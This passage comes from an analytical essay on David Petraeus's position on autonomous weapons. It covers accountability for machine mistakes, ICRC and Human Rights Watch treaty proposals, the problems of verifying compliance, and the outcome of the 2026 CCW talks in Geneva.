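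Limits set in advance could slow an exchange of strikes. A commander might cap the number of strikes, forbid machines to fire back across a border, or make a formation withdraw and await orders if it meets unexpected resistance. Each limit also slows the commander's own forces, so a commander who believes that the slower side loses will be reluctant to set tight ones. Under such limits, a person still makes decisions about escalation, but only for a whole class of strikes before any of them takes place. That may be adequate for a two-hour mission against tanks, but it is a poor substitute for judgment in a crisis, where the political meaning of a strike can change while the machines are in the air.

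### Who answers for a mistake?

After the shooting in Khowst, Ramos immediately told his commander that the decision and the responsibility were his own. Under Petraeus's scheme, a commander could say the same about an order to a machine. Petraeus and Flanagan write that commanders will "retain responsibility for intent, limits, and accountability". This covers a reckless order well enough, but it is less clear who is responsible when software carries out a sound order wrongly.

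DiNapoli tries to divide the blame. In his example, a commander sends a drone after a man in his thirties wearing a blue hat, and it kills a civilian:

- If many men in the area fitted the description, or the real target had no hat, the commander and the intelligence staff are primarily responsible.
- If the drone mistook a yellow hat for a blue one, responsibility may lie with the people who designed and tested it.
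- If the drone could never tell blue from yellow and the commander didn't know, the fault may lie with those who trained its operators.

By that reasoning, in the Zaporizhzhia case, whoever made fuel canisters a target would be responsible for that choice, and the designers and testers might be responsible for the faulty flight path. DiNapoli adds that assigning blame requires records. A drone that explodes while out of contact may destroy the best record of what its sensors detected, so a commander who plans to operate under jamming also has to plan for investigations with little evidence.

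Castellanos-Jankiewicz (2026), in *AI Is Killing Autonomously. Time for New Rules*, thinks the difficulty goes deeper, because the law governs human decisions and fits such killings badly. He quotes Kokhanovskyy, the developer who described the 2024 test near Chasiv Yar, as saying of the chosen area, "We just launch it and we know everything will be dead." But somebody chose that area and launched the drones knowing this, and a court could examine that human decision. The chapter *Responsibility in Machine-Age Warfare* (2026) supports Petraeus here, arguing that any gap in accountability comes from deliberate or negligent choices by institutions and is not inherent in the technology.

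Institutions do make such choices badly, though. DiNapoli cites the destroyer USS *John S. McCain*, which collided with a tanker near Singapore in 2017, killing ten sailors. The Navy blamed the crew and charged the captain with homicide. Federal investigators later found that the design of the ship's touch-screen steering system had made the crew's errors more likely, but nobody involved in developing or introducing it is known to have faced consequences. A rule that the commander is always accountable could likewise give the public someone to blame while the people who understood the software's faults escape attention.

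### Has his view changed since 2017?

The core of his position dates to at least 2017, when Petraeus wrote in *As machines wage war, human nature endures* that human beings would continue to set the parameters for autonomous weapons and that leaders would still make the key decisions. He also warned that technical innovation often advances faster than ethics, and argued that security would depend more on moral imagination and the ability to develop "concepts of restraint" than on technological breakthroughs.

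In June 2019, Axios' *Automated war* quoted him saying "we might be doomed" if technology started "making big decisions on its own". The report does not specify which decisions he counted as big. He has since reversed his view if he meant the decision to kill, but he still holds it if he meant starting or widening a war, since the 2026 essay reserves escalation for people.

He has remained uneasy. In 2023 he agreed with Bergen that swarms of AI-guided drones were a dystopian prospect, but added that they should be as frightening as possible to deter anyone from starting a war. He later told MacAlpine in Kyiv that there were "very legitimate concerns" about attacks with no human in the loop. Asked whether this frightened him, he said of course it did, but a CIA director learns to deal with the world as it is. His emphasis has changed most. In 2017 he set restraint as the main task for the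 future, but in 2026 he treats it mostly as one part of designing forces that can win.

His latest forecast could also shift some decisions from people to machines. In October 2026 TechSpot reported that he expects "agentic AI staff officers" by 2030, which would never sleep, eat or take a break. Human staff officers gather information, draft plans and present options to a commander, who chooses among them. Software could do the staff's work and still leave the choice to a person. But the result depends heavily on which options are presented, and a commander with a minute to pick among three machine-written plans may just approve the first one listed.

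Petraeus also expects AI models that improve themselves, though the report doesn't detail how militaries would test them. DiNapoli's version of control depends on testing, which would be undermined if a model changed after its trials. If Petraeus is right, self-improving models and algorithms written by AI would bring software into the part of the work that the March essay assigns to commanders. He has not withdrawn the essay's list of human decisions, but he has not explained how a commander would check the advice behind them.

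Admiral Brad Cooper, who now holds Petraeus's former post as head of US Central Command, would leave more of the decision to people. TechSpot quotes him saying that humans will "always make final decisions on what to shoot" and when. Petraeus might call an order covering a whole class of targets a final decision about what to shoot, but under his scheme the software decides when. Cooper's promise is also stricter than Pentagon policy, so a successor could abandon it without breaking the current directive.

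## How does his position compare with calls for a ban?

Petraeus does not appear to have said publicly whether he would support a treaty on autonomous weapons. Axios mentioned a call for a ban by António Guterres, the UN secretary-general, when it published Petraeus's 2019 warning about machines making big decisions, but it didn't report what Petraeus thought of a ban. Readers have to infer his view from the limits he would set and the reasons he gives for building the weapons. The comparison also depends on what campaigners want, and most of them now ask for a mixture of bans and regulations.

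### What the proposals would prohibit

Stop Killer Robots, the main campaign and a coalition of more than 300 organisations, seeks a treaty to "prohibit and regulate" autonomous weapons, according to its *About Us* page. Its guide for policymakers, *Stopping Killer Robots* (2021), proposes letting states keep some of these weapons, subject to obligations that ensure "meaningful human control". This roughly means that a person understands and influences each use of force well enough to be held responsible for it.

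Human Rights Watch's *New Weapons, Proven Precedent* explains how such a treaty could work. States would accept a general duty to keep meaningful human control over the use of force. They would ban weapons that by their nature attack without it, and weapons that use data such as weight, heat or sound to target people. Other weapons that select targets with sensors would remain legal if their users met specific duties. In an older text, Human Rights Watch took a stricter position, arguing that rules allowing fully autonomous weapons to exist "would not suffice", and that confining them to certain places would neither stop them from spreading nor protect human dignity.

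The most detailed proposal comes from the International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC), the humanitarian organisation behind the Geneva Conventions. The ICRC's *Autonomous Weapon Systems and International Humanitarian Law* (2026) calls for a ban on weapons whose behaviour the user can't understand, predict and explain, and on weapons designed or used to target people directly. All other autonomous weapons would have to meet these conditions:

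- They attack only objects that are military by nature, such as warships and radars.
- Their users limit the area, the duration and the number of attacks.
- They operate only where there are no civilians or civilian objects.
- As far as feasible, a person can supervise them, intervene and switch them off. Where that isn't feasible, they must be able to destroy or disable themselves.

The proposal covers only weapons that both select a target and attack it without human intervention. It does not cover software that only navigates or follows a target a person has already chosen. Ukrainian pilots normally lock their drones onto a target themselves, so the proposal would not affect most of Ukraine's current AI-assisted strikes.

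Paul Scharre of the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, called the ICRC's position nuanced when it first appeared, according to Defense One (2021). He predicted that if states took up the recommendations, they would argue about what terms such as "unpredictable" mean. Much of the difference between Petraeus's position and the ICRC's depends on how "unpredictable" is defined.

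### His limits and theirs

| Question | Petraeus | Treaty proposals |
|---|---|---|
| Limits on area, time and targets | The commander chooses them for each mission | The ICRC would make them compulsory and exclude places with civilians |
| Human approval of each attack | Only for cases the commander reserves | Campaigners want human control over each attack, while the ICRC wants the user to assess every possible strike in advance |
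| Power to abort | While the link works | The ICRC wants it wherever feasible, with self-destruction or self-neutralisation as the fallback |
| Attacks on people | Not ruled out | The ICRC would ban them, and Human Rights Watch would ban weapons that select people from sensor data |
| Accountability | The commander remains responsible | The ICRC says people must judge whether attacks are lawful and answer for that judgment |
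| Binding international law | No known position | Essential |

Petraeus's position overlaps with the ICRC's more than the word "ban" suggests. The armoured vehicles targeted in his and Flanagan's corridor order are military by nature, and the commander could add a deadline and a maximum number of strikes. Losing the radio link wouldn't necessarily break the ICRC's rules either, if supervision wasn't feasible and the machines could disable themselves.

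The mission would break the ICRC's limits, though, because there are civilians in the hospital in the corridor. Asking a human about nearby targets would not be enough. On a plain reading, the ICRC would not allow the mission unless the commander redrew the corridor to exclude every place with civilians. It might then cover an evacuated stretch of the front, but not an inhabited town.

The ICRC also says machine learning and certain swarm technologies are likely to make a weapon's effects unpredictable. Petraeus's formations would probably use both. A strict reading of the rule would prohibit most of what he forecasts. Some formations might pass if states accepted extensive testing as evidence of predictability. But the ICRC says a state must carry out a new legal review whenever a change affects how a weapon selects or attacks targets. An army that changed its targeting software every two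 weeks would need 26 reviews a year for each type of drone.

Campaigners disagree with him most sharply about what a human must approve. *Killer Robots and the Concept of Meaningful Human Control*, from the Harvard Law School International Human Rights Clinic, argues that "humans should exercise control over individual attacks, not simply overall operations." In Petraeus's account, the commander controls the operation. Controlling an attack might not always require a person to press a button, but a commander who doesn't know which vehicle the machine will hit, or when, has little control over that attack.

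The ICRC's proposed ban on targeting people would protect soldiers as well as civilians. It would still allow a machine to destroy a tank with its crew inside, but not to attack a soldier walking alongside. The cases differ because a tank remains a military object, whereas a soldier who surrenders or is badly wounded gains legal protection at once, and software may fail to detect this. The ban would restrict an army that wants to automate the killing of infantry more than any other part of the treaty.

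### Why he would probably oppose a strict ban

His interviews suggest three reasons, though he has not presented any of them as an argument about a treaty.

Petraeus's remark to MacAlpine about dealing with the world "the way it is" is, on its own, weak grounds for rejecting rules. Anti-personnel landmines were in use in 1997, and most states banned them anyway. He also said that "we're gonna have to figure out how we come to grips with" drones flown by algorithms, and a treaty could be part of that.

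His second reason is that rivals won't wait. In his House of Lords lecture (*The UK can lead NATO in the war of the future*, 2026), Petraeus presented the choice as leading the transformation of warfare or having to catch up with those who did. A few days later he told Hauschild that defenders can currently bring down 90 per cent of drones, but that whoever gets swarms first "will have made a leap forward". Someone with this view is unlikely to accept limits on American swarms without confidence that Russia and China are observing them too.

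The third is deterrence, which was why he told Bergen in a 2023 Audible interview that swarms should be frightening. He also said that deterrence depends on what an adversary thinks of a country's capabilities and of its will to use them.

Autonomous software is an awkward deterrent because an adversary can't easily see it. A government can demonstrate a swarm, but each demonstration helps the other side work out how to copy or defeat it. Frightening weapons can also make a crisis more dangerous. Klare (2019), in *Autonomous Weapons Systems and the Laws of War*, imagines unmanned vessels chasing a submarine that carries nuclear missiles. The submarine's captain might fire the missiles for fear of losing them. Deterrence is supposed to stop governments from choosing war, but it gives less protection against a war started by a frightened captain or, as Petraeus and Flanagan themselves warn,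 by machines responding to each other.

The ICRC's proposal would leave some of this deterrent in place. Petraeus was thinking of a possible war in the Indo-Pacific, where many targets would be warships, aircraft and missiles. The proposal would allow autonomous attacks on such targets if the weapons were predictable and no civilians were present. The condition about civilians would be hard to meet in busy shipping lanes such as the Taiwan Strait.

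Senior American officers disagree about autonomous weapons. David Deptula, a retired Air Force lieutenant general, argues against a ban. Philip Breedlove, a former NATO supreme commander, doubts that truly autonomous weapons exist. Whether they do depends partly on the definition, since the ICRC counts even landmines as rudimentary autonomous weapons. Paul Selva, then vice-chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, told senators in 2017 that he didn't think it reasonable to put robots in charge of whether to take a human life. Petraeus would let a machine make that choice within limits set by a commander, which seems to go further than Selva wanted.

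Another general seems more open to a treaty. Princeton Engineering quotes a speaker called Allen, apparently John Allen, the retired Marine general who succeeded Petraeus in Afghanistan. Allen said countries could discuss either a full ban or a treaty permitting only certain uses. He expected some states to break the rules, but thought a coalition of democracies could put heavy pressure on them.

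### Could anyone check?

Inspecting a drone's hardware would not show whether the pilot or the software selects its targets. Inspectors would have to examine the software, and an army could install a different version after they left.

The number of drones makes inspecting them harder. In an extract from their March essay, *The autonomous battlefield and why the U.S. military isn’t ready for it*, Petraeus and Flanagan say that Ukraine assembled about 3.5 million drones in 2025 and could make seven million in 2026. At the 2026 rate, examining one drone in a thousand would take 7,000 inspections a year, and each result would be reliable only until the drone's next update.

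*AI and Arms Control* accepts part of this objection. AI has many civilian uses, so a ban on all military AI is probably infeasible, but states might still prohibit or regulate particular uses.

Advocates reply that earlier treaties did something similar. In 1995, states banned lasers designed to blind people before any army had used one. Human Rights Watch points out that surgeons still use lasers on eyes and armies still use them against equipment. The 1997 treaty on anti-personnel mines bans mines that a victim sets off but not those that a soldier detonates by command. A Claymore mine can work either way, depending on whether soldiers fit it with a tripwire. A treaty could treat a drone with two software modes much the same way.

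The laser treaty is a weaker precedent than the mine treaty. The ICRC says that full compliance with the laser treaty was possible because nobody had fielded the weapons, but it also says that armies already use autonomous weapons. Mines are a closer match because armies had used them for decades before the treaty. The number of mine victims has fallen greatly since then, but the ICRC acknowledges that some military powers are reluctant to give mines up before their potential adversaries do. If Petraeus is right about rivals, some powers would be similarly reluctant to give up autonomous weapons.

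A tripwire is also easier to prove than a software setting. If a drone kills a soldier, investigators must establish that no pilot chose him. Even if they recover readable code from the wreckage, it may not settle the question, as with the Russian drone reported in August 2026. A treaty could still discourage manufacturers from advertising such weapons and armies from writing them into doctrine, but it would be much less effective against a government willing to cheat secretly.

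### The arms race argument

Both sides appeal to the danger of an arms race. Klare warned in 2019 that states hurrying to match their rivals might field autonomous weapons before they understood the weapons' limits. He also cited a 2018 Congressional Research Service report suggesting that the American military might feel compelled to build fully autonomous weapons if its enemies did. Petraeus's remarks imply that the United States should move faster, while campaigners conclude that states should agree on limits before competition makes that harder.

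Scharre doubts that "arms race" is the right term. He told Rodriguez in October 2025 that AI accounts for only about 1 per cent of the US defence budget, and that countries are really competing over whose institutions can adopt it successfully. Petraeus makes a similar point when he complains about doctrine and training. Scharre considers bans unlikely but thinks "circuit breakers" are vital.

How much a country would lose by accepting limits on autonomous weapons depends on how much a rival could gain by secretly breaking them. In Ukraine, most of the current benefit of autonomy seems to come from navigation, which the ICRC's proposal would allow. An army that secretly let its drones choose targets as well would gain an advantage in heavily jammed areas, but probably not a decisive one. It would be much more tempted to secretly build a swarm that nobody could stop. The case against limits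 is therefore stronger if Petraeus is right about swarms, which were still small experiments in 2025.

### What states decided in 2026

States negotiate on these weapons mainly through the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW), a UN treaty with 128 parties. Decisions require consensus, so a single country can block them. Stop Killer Robots' *Autonomous Weapons Systems* (2025) says that a group of government experts had instructions to draft elements of an instrument "without prejudging its nature", which left open whether the instrument would be binding.

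On 4 September 2026, the last scheduled day of the experts' meeting, Le Poidevin (2026) reported in *Opposition by US and Russia raises doubts over autonomous weapons talks outcome* that American and Russian opposition might prevent an agreement, but the countries agreed on a text the next day. Hauschild described the text as non-binding but capable of leading to a treaty. In *Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons*, Løvold (2026), who favours binding rules, calls it heavily watered down.

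The CCW's review conference opened in Geneva on 16 November. *US will say "no" to global ban on killer robots* (Edwards, 2026) reports that Stop Killer Robots counted 130 countries in favour of a binding instrument and only about a dozen against. The UN human rights chief, Volker Türk, called for bans much like those the ICRC proposes. *Geneva talks on autonomous weapons end with minimal consensus* (Ziegler, 2026) reports that nearly 100 countries at the conference supported negotiations on a binding ban. Stop Killer Robots' total may be higher because it includes countries outside the CCW.

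‘You cannot hold a machine accountable’ (Stanciuc, 2026), drawing on NPR and Politico, reports that Russia objected to the agenda on the first day and resisted formal negotiations all week, while the United States proposed five more years of talks on optional guidelines. EU diplomats told Politico that Britain, South Korea, Japan, Turkey and Israel also resisted binding rules. France wanted a document with binding and non-binding parts, while Germany backed an "international instrument" instead of a binding protocol. The American proposal would leave commanders the discretion Petraeus wants for them, but he has not endorsed it.

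Løvold describes how the text grew weaker. Early in the week, a clear majority backed a plan to negotiate a binding protocol by 2028, and about a dozen countries wanted to finish within a year. By around two o'clock on Saturday morning, the draft committed states only to "negotiate, by consensus, an instrument, including prohibitions and restrictions". Russia reportedly objected to the word "negotiate" and to the mention of prohibitions. An hour and a half later, "elaborate" had replaced "negotiate", and the mention of prohibitions was gone. Stanciuc says that Ireland, Brazil, Belgium and Austria softened their positions in the final hours, and that a Brazilian diplomat attributed this to fear of leaving with nothing.

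Under the final decision, announced at 4:30 a.m. on 21 November, government experts must report back in 2028. The decision doesn't require the instrument to be legally binding. The Swiss government, whose ambassador chaired the conference, nevertheless called the result "a significant step forward" because states had agreed to begin drafting, according to the statement that Ziegler reproduces. However, Russia or the United States can still stop the instrument from becoming law.

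Løvold thinks that states wanting binding rules will have to negotiate them outside the CCW. After the CCW tightened its restrictions on landmines in 1996, most states decided that these were still too weak on anti-personnel mines and adopted a separate ban the following year. A similar treaty on autonomous weapons wouldn't need Russian or American consent, but it would bind only the countries that joined. Human Rights Watch argues that a ban also stigmatises a weapon and so can influence governments that never sign.

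On 3 December 2026, less than two weeks after the conference, the ICRC's law and policy blog published *Machines should not make life and death decisions* (2026), which calls for a specific ban on autonomous weapons that target people. A treaty limited to that ban would still let Petraeus's formation hunt armoured vehicles in its corridor, but not the soldiers around them.
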